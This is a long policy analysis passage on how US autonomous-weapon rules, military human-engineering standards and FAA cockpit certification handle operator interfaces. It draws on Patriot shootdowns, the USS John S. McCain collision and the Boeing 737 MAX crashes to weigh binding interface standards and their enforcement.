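The directive's 2023 text requires the interfaces of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give transparent feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

Most of this wording dates from 2012. The main addition is an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly shows which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown lacked this information.

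The Department of Defense originally required interfaces to provide "traceable" feedback, but the 2023 version of its directive requires "transparent" feedback instead. Neither version defines the term it uses. Presumably, traceable feedback lets someone work back from a display to the data behind it, while transparent feedback lets an operator see what the system is doing now. If so, the change helps operators more than investigators, but investigators probably lost little because the new version separately requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit.

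Human Rights Watch also noticed that "shall" had become "will" throughout, which could make a duty sound like a prediction. A Pentagon official replied that the department's style guide required the change, and the guide does tell writers not to use "shall".

### Two senior reviews

An armed service that wanted a drone to search an area for radar vehicles and attack any it found, with no operator able to call it off, would need approval from three senior officials. It would need this approval before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

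Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also verify that the drone will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for further input, and that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The list does not mention the interface, though a design that gave people no opportunity for judgment should fail.

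Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that its interface meets the three requirements. They must also verify that the service has demonstrated that the interface, training and procedures together allow appropriate judgement and lawful use.

But by then the service has a nearly finished weapon that it wants to use. Chapanis could fix a cockpit that late with a rubber wheel, but a display that needs new software or a larger crew would be much harder to change.

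If the service later gives the drone a substantially different set of targets or sends it to a substantially different environment, the service needs both approvals again. The directive is therefore stronger on modified weapons than the UN text that states adopted in September 2026.

### Weapons that skip the reviews

The interface requirements cover more weapons than the senior reviews do. The Department of Defense exempts four classes from review, and the 2023 version widened the exemption for defensive systems:

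| Class of weapon | Exempt in 2012? | Exempt in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, but drones that lost contact must not select new targets alone | Yes, if they have no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised defenses of bases and crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks | Yes, for local defense | Yes, including networked defenses located elsewhere |
| Operator-supervised defenses of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels | No | Yes |
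| Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers | Yes | Yes |

A Patriot-type battery counts as an autonomous weapon because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew usually selects the targets. But operators supervise that mode, and it is meant to defend places against missiles that arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. The battery would therefore appear to be exempt from the senior reviews.

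The exemption for bases may not apply. It covers "static defense", which describes a battery beside an airfield better than one advancing with an army. It also allows only "materiel" as a target, and a piloted jet does not clearly fit that term. But the exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, and the Pentagon does not intend missile defenses to fire at friendly jets.

So the kind of weapon with some of the best-documented interface failures is exempt from the review in which senior officials must check the interface. The three requirements still apply. The service that owns the weapon must test it realistically and certify that its operators are trained. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require a written record of why the weapon is exempt, but that record need not assess the interface.

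The exemption also removes a check that might have revealed the standby practice of 2003 if the directive had existed then. The directive defines a "state transition matrix", which shows how a system can move from one operating state to another. Testers who compiled one for Patriot could have found the dangerous step from standby to ready.

But the directive calls for retesting mainly when the system or its operational environment changes, and the standby practice changed only a procedure. For a weapon that goes through senior review, officials must verify before fielding that someone is monitoring changes in "use" that could contribute to failures, but an exempt battery has no such review. Commanders must use every weapon consistently with its testing, training and procedures. This requirement arguably would have ruled out the standby practice, but only if somebody had noticed the inconsistency.

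There is a reasonable case for the exemption because these defenses protect people and fire at objects. Human Rights Watch accepts that the exemption "may be legitimate". The Pentagon could keep the exemption from the full review but have someone outside the military service that owns the system test the interface.

Another gap is software that recommends targets but does not fire. The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a separate targeting program may not have to meet the interface requirements, even if an operator relies on its screen to choose a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which might bring such a program's screen under the rule.

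### Urgent need and acceptable risk

In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews otherwise required for a weapon. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or set an expiry date for a waiver.

The waiver removes the senior officials' duty to verify that a weapon meets the interface requirements, but the requirements themselves still apply because they are in a different part of the directive. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, although the services still have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews.

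Congress has since enacted a section titled "Notification of waivers", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The title suggests that lawmakers should now be told about waivers. Notification makes a waiver harder to hide, but it doesn't test the interface.

Like the UN draft, the directive sets no numerical requirements for interfaces, such as ARI's five-second minimum decision time. It leaves such details to others. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, which would include most displays and controls. The under secretary also oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but these concern how the weapon's autonomy performs, not how well an operator understands it.

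Even full compliance would leave some errors, because the directive's definition of minimizing failure allows some risk for the sake of the mission. Suppose an extra check halves a battery's mistaken shots but lets one more missile in a hundred reach the airfield. Officials could reject the check and still comply, because the definition doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify who does. But a clearer mode display wouldn't let more missiles through, so the need to accept some risk doesn't justify leaving the interface requirement vague.

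### The dispute over "appropriate" judgement

Human Rights Watch's main complaint about the wording is that neither version explains what an appropriate level of human judgement is or who decides. It also objects that the testing rules were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected in the 2012 version, but only have to give "sufficient confidence" of this in the 2023 version. The newer wording is more accurate, because no test can guarantee that a weapon will never fail, but it still needs a figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

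Human Rights Watch also criticized the 2023 directive's new definition of an unintended engagement, but this criticism is weaker because the full definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The directive redefined an unintended engagement as force used "against" unintended people or objects, where it had previously covered force "resulting in damage" to them. Human Rights Watch feared that this change would leave out harm to civilian infrastructure that nobody had aimed at.

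The Pentagon defends the directive's flexibility as deliberate. The primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. On this view, human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of deciding how, when and where to use it. The Pentagon official who briefed campaigners in 2023 said that removing "control" from one passage had kept the focus on judgement.

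The defense is persuasive about time, since a missile crew cannot deliberate as long as a planner choosing a bridge to bomb next week. It is much less persuasive about displays, because both need to know what will happen when they give an order.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, though public descriptions sometimes make it sound stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon official's claim that it keeps a human "in the loop", a phrase the directive doesn't use.

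It is also unclear whether the reviews have ever changed an interface. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that had met them had received a waiver. When Human Rights Watch asked in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon was still quiet about the reviews that October. Secrecy about a new weapon may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the rule works.

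The Gettysburg's shootdown of the F/A-18F in 2024 is some evidence that the written requirement is not enough. The Pentagon had required feedback on system status for 12 years, yet the people on watch did not know that their identification equipment had failed. This evidence is limited because Aegis is much older than the directive, and the directive does not expressly require the services to refit old consoles.

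### The 2026 rewrite and the Senate bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) responded with a letter about the risks of a hurried rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego added that enemies might deliberately trigger such incidents to get host countries to restrict US access to their bases.

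Annual reviews could improve the interface clause, for example by adding thresholds as researchers develop better tests, but they also give the Pentagon a chance to weaken it. A statute would limit the Pentagon's freedom to weaken the clause, and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on 10 June.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the committee's text would require weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. Weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The text would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria.

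It would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be the most useful part for studying design-induced error, because it would record mistakes that crews caught in time. For example, if several crews nearly fired after misreading the same mode display, the Pentagon could fix the display before the same mistake led a crew to fire.

But "adequate" monitoring data is no easier to test than "transparent" feedback. The committee made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the bill would regulate these weapons while encouraging their spread.

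The provisions had bipartisan support in the committee, where the Republican majority accepted text based largely on a Democratic bill. The House passed its own defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The provisions had not become law by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so it is not yet known whether the rules on supervision, records and near misses will survive.

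## Whether human engineering standards change the weapons that are bought

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have understandable interfaces but leaves engineers to work out what that means. The Pentagon already has detailed standards for interface design. Army assessors checked Patriot against one of them for years before the 2003 shootdowns, so supporters of regulation need to explain why the standards didn't prevent Patriot's interface faults.

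### From "understandable" to a measurement

The standard MIL-STD-1472 sets criteria for finished equipment, from the height of letters to the dimensions of stairs. A companion, MIL-STD-46855, covers the contractor's work in developing that equipment, including running experiments and simulations, applying human engineering to software, and considering how to solve problems that people had with earlier systems. Both standards contribute to human systems integration, the practice of planning for operators, training and workload during a weapon's development. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) requires engineers working for a program manager, the official in charge of a purchase, to identify and manage human systems integration risks throughout the program.

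The Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (1999) is the version of MIL-STD-1472 that was current in 2003. Some of its clauses are much easier to test than others:

| Subject | Wording | Binding? | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of outside light across neighboring displays | "shall vary not more than 3:1" from the brightest part to the darkest | Yes | Use a light meter |
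| Red warning signals | "flash frequency between 3 and 5 Hz" | No, because the clause uses "should" | Count the flashes |
| Failed displays | "shall be immediately apparent to the operator" | Yes | Disable one and see whether the operator notices |
| Workload that the design creates | "shall not exceed operator capabilities" | Yes | First decide what operators are capable of |

The standard also suggests that the text of a warning should fill an angle of at least 8.7 milliradians at the longest expected viewing distance. For an operator 70 centimeters from the screen, that gives

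letter height = 700 mm × 0.0087 ≈ 6 mm

An inspector can therefore check "readable" with a ruler, but there is no such number for "able to supervise." The workload clause limits the demands that a design can place on an operator, which is close to the rule that supporters of binding standards want, but a contractor and an inspector could argue indefinitely about whether a design meets it.

The 1999 standard also gives little guidance on software. According to its foreword, the section on user-computer interfaces provides only basic criteria, because more detail would restrict software designers too much, and was updated only to correct errors. That worry was reasonable, but software was the part of an air-defense operator's job that was changing fastest.

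The 2020 revision has at least one clause that bears on the F/A-18 shootdown. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces it in an audit of a design kit for space software. The clause requires a system to show what a destructive command will do and let the user cancel or confirm it before the command is carried out. A Patriot console that met this requirement might have warned that readying a launcher would fire a missile. But the clause appears under typed command languages, so a contractor could argue that it doesn't cover a launcher control. Astro marked the clause "Not Applicable" to its own kit and noted that application developers often have to meet such requirements themselves. That is reasonable for a supplier of buttons and menus, but a console built with a compliant kit could still fail to meet the standard.

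### When a contractor can leave a clause out

A contractor has to follow these standards when the contract includes them, but even then, not every provision is binding. In an earlier edition of MIL-STD-1472, the Department of Defense explains that "shall" marks a binding provision, while "should" and "may" do not.

Officials can also tailor a standard, choosing and adapting the clauses that suit a purchase. SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), which sets out what contractors should do on defense programs, numbers each "shall" statement separately to make this easier. Tailoring is a sensible way to remove irrelevant requirements, such as rules about ladders when buying a radio. But an official whose program is late can also use it to drop an expensive workload test.

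Similarly, the Pentagon's engineering instruction lists what a program's engineering plan must contain "unless waived" by the official who approves the plan. Under the 1999 standard, buyers should choose between off-the-shelf products according to how well they conform, but a contractor who wants to redesign one needs the buyer's approval. If no available product has a good interface, the buyer may get the least bad one.

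A law that DeLuca quotes in a briefing requires the secretary of defense to "coordinate and manage" human systems integration throughout the department's acquisition programs. But an official could do this diligently and still buy a weapon that its crews can't supervise.

### Twenty years of Patriot reports

During the 2006 test of new Patriot software, the Army officer representing the system's users asked how the Army could have done human-factors work on Patriot for more than 20 years and missed all these problems. To find out, Hawley's team reviewed the assessments and test reports, the oldest of which dated from the mid-1980s, when the Army set up MANPRINT, its human systems integration program.

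The early assessors concentrated on what Hawley calls "1472 issues", such as controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users. These methods suited the early Patriot, which was only a step beyond the missile system it replaced. As designers automated more of the work, the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it, but the assessors kept using the same methods. Asking users for their opinions worked particularly badly by then, because operators who don't understand a new function can't report what they are missing.

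The best-documented problem before 2003 was misclassification, which operational tests had found and software upgrades had not fully fixed. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no one had tested whether they would. It would not have been hard to show ordinary crews mislabeled aircraft on their screens and count how many they fired on.

It is less clear how much the Army knew about the operators. Hawley writes that many of the human problems were beginning to show up in test results, but that the reports never discussed whether people could supervise the system effectively or whether their training was inadequate. The testers probably recorded the problems without identifying their causes. Specialists had written widely about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Vincennes, which could have helped the testers, but the Patriot assessments mention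 neither. Hawley doesn't say how many tests found each problem, so we can't tell from his review how strong the warnings were. Still, his criticism is more credible because he was criticizing his own profession.

When testers did notice a human problem, officials usually dismissed it as a training issue that somebody could fix later, but mostly nobody did. The Army's rules help explain why. If a test found an equipment fault, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan before the system could be released to units, and an independent evaluator monitored the repairs. If it found a training fault, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training, but judged that it had no authority to make them respond. Apparently only the Army's operations staff could order those commands to act, so they could otherwise ignore any problem classed as a training issue.

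Hawley saw this happen after the 2006 test, but it may have worked a little differently in the 1990s. It also can't explain everything, because misclassification was an equipment fault and some officials had the authority to demand a repair. They seem to have lacked the will, partly because Patriot had apparently done so well in the 1991 Gulf War.

The three deaths did not give the human-factors team much more power either. After the 2006 test, the team came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing the software on a promise of later repairs. The request for release mostly did not address the problems with operators and training, although the Army's own inquiry had blamed similar problems for the shootdowns. The test had also been less demanding than it looked, because planners often rewrote events to suit crews who weren't ready for them.

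The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. A few years later, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said almost the same about the latest Patriot test, according to Armed Forces Journal. Both offices found the training inadequate, but neither could lengthen it.

A human-factors objection can stop a program. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration faced what Hawley calls a "safety veto" of its new air traffic control system. Controllers were reluctant to accept it, and tests suggested it might be too unreliable to use. By then the agency had spent more than $3.5 billion. Accepting an objection this late is so expensive that officials have a strong reason to call the problem a training issue instead.

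### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The crew controlled steering and speed through touch screens. The helmsman was struggling to manage both, so the captain ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. While shifting the throttles to a second console, the crew accidentally shifted the steering as well. The helmsman, whose console no longer steered the ship, reported a loss of steering.

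The throttles for the two propeller shafts were also no longer linked. When a sailor tried to slow the ship, only one shaft slowed, which tightened the turn toward the tanker. The steering was in a backup mode that let one console take control from another without the consent of the operator losing control.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in 2019 that the design of the touch-screen controls had made these errors more likely. But it identified the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Either better training or simpler controls might have prevented the collision.

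That August the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on destroyers that had touch-screen ones, as crews had asked. The new levers serve much the same purpose as Chapanis's rubber wheel, since a sailor can see and feel whether the two are in the same position.

The collision and the Navy's response are evidence that standards can fail and that faults can be corrected after people die. The Department of Defense's 1999 standard already called for feedback that shows an operator "without ambiguity" whether a control is working. Either the Navy did not hold the console to that requirement, or the console passed and the requirement was too loose to catch the fault. The correction came two years after the collision, in peacetime, and after the Navy had lost its own sailors. A physical throttle also does not put a captain at a disadvantage in a fight. The Navy's response is therefore some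 evidence that an armed service will repair a confusing control, but weak evidence about repairs that would slow a weapon down.

### Buying faster

Since 2025 the Pentagon has been trying to remove delays from procurement, especially for drones and counter-drone weapons. The War Zone's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense* describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July 2025 order to speed up the supply of small drones, some of them armed. The next month Hegseth created a task force, JIATF-401, to run counter-drone work. It replaced an office that had "struggled to compel the different services" to take part, according to an Army official in Nextgov's *Pentagon stands up new task force to coordinate anti-drone efforts* (2025).

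Hegseth went further in a memorandum released on 2 October 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum addresses "often arduous" safety reviews and requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a copy of the department's announcement, gives the details. An official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must send the task force a written reason. If an official does nothing for 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

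A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed in November. It tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections mainly changed which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

Much of this is reasonable, since drones have been flying over US bases and a second identical review is unlikely to find a fault that the first one missed. The memorandum doesn't authorize anyone to compromise safety. Its limit on repeat reviews also depends partly on how a unit uses the system, so a new procedure like Patriot's standby practice could arguably trigger another review if somebody recognized it as a material change.

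The announcement describes a penalty for only one kind of mistake. An official who delays a system because operators misread its display has to justify the delay, but one who approves it has no matching duty to record what might happen if the operators are wrong. Officials may also give interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is "low or manageable", but tests that leave out tired or overloaded operators will understate the risk.

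The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that in February 2026, US border officers near El Paso used a laser weapon borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones. They had not coordinated with the aviation regulator, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. The incident happened before either version of the memorandum, so faster approvals under it did not cause the mistake, and it isn't clear whether the laser's display contributed. But it suggests what faster approvals could lead to, because the officers misidentified a target with a newly supplied weapon, on a US base, with no battle going on.

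In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of how well the services were following the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026) records that in June the office changed the subject of the review to whether the systems work together. That is useful to know, but it doesn't establish whether the services tested the systems properly.

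The standards have survived. A standards retailer lists the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), a revision of MIL-STD-1472, as current. The operational testing office also still existed in June 2026, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting its budget. A smaller office could keep testing weapons but have fewer people to notice when a crew is confused.

### The power to refuse

The standards are weaker in enforcement than in content. Suppose that in 2000 the Army had adopted an excellent rule requiring Patriot crews to stop 90 percent of mistaken engagements. A crew's failure would have counted as a training issue, and nobody would have had to fix it. If the Army had instead kept its vague standards but let the evaluator block new software until every command responsible for a known fault produced a plan, those commands would have had to address the misclassification problem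 before the war. The second change would probably have done more good, though a numerical standard would have made it much easier for the evaluator to defend a refusal.

This history only weakly supports the view that wartime pressure prevents good design. Patriot's faults went unrepaired through many years when the Army was under no great pressure to fire it, so ordinary bureaucracy was enough to keep them from being fixed. That somewhat helps the case for regulation, since a government can change its bureaucracy more easily than it can change war. But another design standard is unlikely to help much if the official who wants the weapon can also waive the standard.

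The counter-drone memorandum is a workable model because it requires every obstacle to approval to have a named owner, a deadline and a route to a higher authority. The training faults in Patriot were never handled this way. The Pentagon could apply the same procedure when a weapon's operators fail a test, and require whoever releases the weapon for use anyway to accept the risk in writing.

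## What aircraft certification shows about regulating interfaces

Patriot's evaluators had no power to make anyone fix a training fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an airliner whose cockpit leads trained pilots into errors, and an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft. The manufacturer must show that the design is acceptable before the FAA certifies it, and Mary Cummings would require much the same of weapon makers. Civil aviation is the best available example of what supporters of binding interface standards want.

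### From a general duty to a test

The current US rule, 14 CFR 25.1302 (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*), requires a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the cockpit equipment is intended for. The equipment must provide the controls and information pilots need in a "clear and unambiguous manner", behave predictably, and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service.

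EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, adopted a nearly identical rule several years earlier, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Its guidance uses the phrase "design-induced flight crew error."

"Predictable and unambiguous" seems about as hard to test as the Pentagon's "readily understandable". Before the US rule took effect, the aircraft maker Cessna said it liked the content but called the criteria "highly subjective" and expected regulators to disagree about them. The FAA replied in the notice announcing the rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), that disagreement came from having no criteria at all.

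The FAA also published guidance under the same title, which turns the duty into a series of steps:

1. The manufacturer lists the controls, displays and automated functions that pilots use, and the tasks that each one supports.
2. It rates each feature for novelty, complexity and integration with other systems, and agrees with the FAA on which features need extra scrutiny.
3. It draws up a matrix showing how it will prove that each feature meets each requirement that applies to it.
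4. It gathers the evidence.
5. The FAA decides whether the evidence meets the success criteria and, if so, finds that the design complies.

For a simple feature, the evidence may be a drawing, a calculation or a comparison with equipment the FAA has already approved. Newer and more complex features usually need trials with people. In what the FAA calls an evaluation, the company can use a mock-up, and usually no FAA official attends. In a test, an official is present and the equipment has to match the design the company wants certified. Companies can use simulators for emergencies too dangerous to create in flight.

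The FAA gives the example of an autopilot whose response to a button depends on which mode is already active. Suppose a company puts 20 pilots in a simulator and asks each of them, before they press the button, what the airplane will do. The company and the FAA have agreed that at least 19 must answer correctly, but only 15 do. The company has then failed to show compliance, and it has to change the design or find better evidence. (The numbers are invented, and the guidance sets no general pass mark.)

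Someone has to choose the task, the conditions and the pass mark beforehand, which makes the duty one that a company can fail. The order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" had the same defect as the autopilot button.

Regulators used to accept aircraft designs that they knew contributed to errors, on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate. The same habit did much harm in the Patriot program, and the FAA now considers it often inappropriate in its guidance. The FAA wants designs that let pilots notice and correct a mistake, make its effects obvious, discourage it with a guard or confirmation step, or prevent it from causing harm.

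But the FAA declined to require that pilots stay actively involved with every system. The pilots' union had asked for a rule promoting active involvement, so that crews would understand the situation better and notice failures sooner. The FAA thought that requiring it for every system could add too much workload. A regulator that takes human error seriously may therefore choose to give people less to do, which would disappoint some supporters of human control over weapons.

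### How much safety the rule adds

It is hard to tell how many accidents the rule has prevented. The FAA thought that complying with the European standard made errors less likely and easier to correct, but it didn't estimate by how much. It expected no additional safety benefit from the US version, because manufacturers already met the European one or intended to. Comparing accidents before and after 2013 would therefore reveal little about the rule's effect.

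There were also few new aircraft to study. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, told the FAA that companies had certified very few entirely new designs since 2006. Most projects modified existing aircraft and often did not have to meet the latest rules.

Even with more new designs, accidents are so rare that the rule's effect would be hard to detect. Suppose older designs have one fatal accident per five million flights, and the rule prevents one accident in five. Over 50 million flights by each group, the older designs would have about 10 accidents and the newer ones about 8. The standard deviation of the difference is √(10 + 8), or about 4.2, so chance could easily hide a real difference of two. The newer aircraft would probably also have better engines, their pilots might be better trained, and airlines may have learned from more incident reports. Even a clear difference in accidents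 would therefore not show whether the rule or another improvement had caused it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of an interface by counting errors instead of accidents. They can test the same pilots in a simulator with two versions of a display and hold everything else constant, much as Joseph Weitz did with handles in the 1940s. Such experiments give good reason to believe particular design features work. They don't justify crediting the certification rule with aviation's whole safety record, and supporters of weapon standards shouldn't cite that record as evidence.

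### The 737 MAX

Certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds later, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times.

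Boeing classified the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The classification depended on pilots recognizing the problem and correcting it promptly. Boeing checked this with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the tail movement and not a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

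Three crews faced the real fault, because the Lion Air aircraft had also malfunctioned on its previous flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crews responded differently from one another and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The earlier Lion Air flight landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the tail motor.

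The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's Democratic staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a Boeing simulator trial in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report this warning sign to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

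The FAA also relied on Boeing employees authorized to check compliance on its behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, two problems that later contributed to both crashes. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Delegation gives a regulator expertise it may lack, but it depends on employees reporting problems that could delay their employer's product.

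Boeing also benefited from the rules for modified aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. A manufacturer can ask to keep an older standard if the newer one would add little safety or would be impractical, including when it would cost too much for the benefit. In 2012 Boeing staff concluded that the 737's warning system would not meet the latest rule on crew alerts. They planned to argue that compliance would cost too much, and the FAA accepted the argument. The committee's staff cite experts who think a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

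The interface rule probably did not apply to the MAX in the United States. The FAA normally requires a significantly modified aircraft to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for certification. Boeing applied in 2012, and 25.1302 took effect in 2013. The crashes are therefore weak evidence against the rule, but they strongly suggest that a good rule can fail to cover a product that needs it. Weapons could have the same problem, because armies keep them for decades and upgrade them. If a new standard exempted modified systems, a battery like Patriot could remain exempt indefinitely.

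Experts disagree about whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have prevented the crashes. An international panel found that the process for modified aircraft did not adequately address human factors or the combined effects of many changes. But experts interviewed by a US Department of Transportation committee said a new certificate would not have produced a safer airplane. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". A new certificate would have removed the exception for crew alerts, which might have helped, but it would not by itself have made Boeing simulate the faulty sensor.

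### What changed after the crashes

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert a fault could trigger when predicting how pilots will respond to it. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking those predictions and to require systems that help pilots decide what to do first.

Congress addressed two of the clearest failures in the MAX's certification when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also limits the certification work the FAA can delegate until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior.

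The law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required additional safety features across the MAX fleet, including another source of data on the wing's angle and a way to silence false stall warnings. One argument for the exemption was safety, since pilots who switch between versions of the 737 may make fewer mistakes if the cockpits match. Still, Congress relaxed its own interface requirement when it could have delayed a product, in peacetime and only four years after the first crash.

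The wording of 25.1302 had not changed by August 2026, according to eCFR, and the FAA still listed its 2013 guidance as active in late 2025. The reforms mainly gave the regulator more information and more control over the manufacturer's assumptions. For weapons, too, access to the developer's test results may matter more than more design requirements.

### Whether the same conditions hold for weapons

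Aviation's model depends on an independent regulator, public accident reports, long service in a fairly stable environment, and the absence of an adversary. Weapons only partly meet these conditions.

Independent oversight is difficult because a defense ministry usually buys the weapon, operates it and decides whether it is safe. In civil aviation, even the investigator is separate from the regulator. The NTSB has told the Senate that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies equipment, so it can criticize a certificate without defending a decision of its own. The Navy, by contrast, conducted its own investigation of the Gettysburg's mistake. A government could create a separate weapons regulator, but its powers would still be harder to use than the FAA's. When the FAA grounded the MAX, airlines could fly other aircraft, but an airfield with only one missile battery might have nothing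 to replace it.

Public reports helped regulators outside the United States check the FAA's work. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Investigations of weapons are often secret, but an army could share the full evidence with a certifying office and with allies that use the same weapon. That would help engineers find faults, but outsiders still could not judge whether the office was doing its job.

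Airliners also accumulate far more operating experience than weapons do. One airliner may make more flights in a week than there were engagements by US Patriot units in the whole 2003 campaign. But batteries also track and label aircraft when nobody fires, so an army could record every wrong label and how long the operator took to notice it. This would give a much larger sample, although the operators would not be under attack. Long service can also create false confidence, because a familiar aircraft may contain a new function such as MCAS.

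The biggest difference between aircraft and weapons is that weapons face an adversary. The US rule covers errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service, but its requirement to help crews manage errors excludes those that result from malice, recklessness or violence. EASA assumes that the crew acts in good faith. These limits concern the pilots' own conduct, but they suit a setting where nobody is normally trying to make pilots misread their instruments. An enemy who learns how an air-defense battery labels aircraft can design a decoy to fool it, and a test that the battery passed last year may then be weak evidence of how it will perform.

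An adversary, like the race for speed, threatens time-consuming checks more than clear displays. Certification therefore transfers well to firing controls and displays of engagement modes, but less well to workload limits, which testers would have to recheck regularly against people playing a resourceful enemy.

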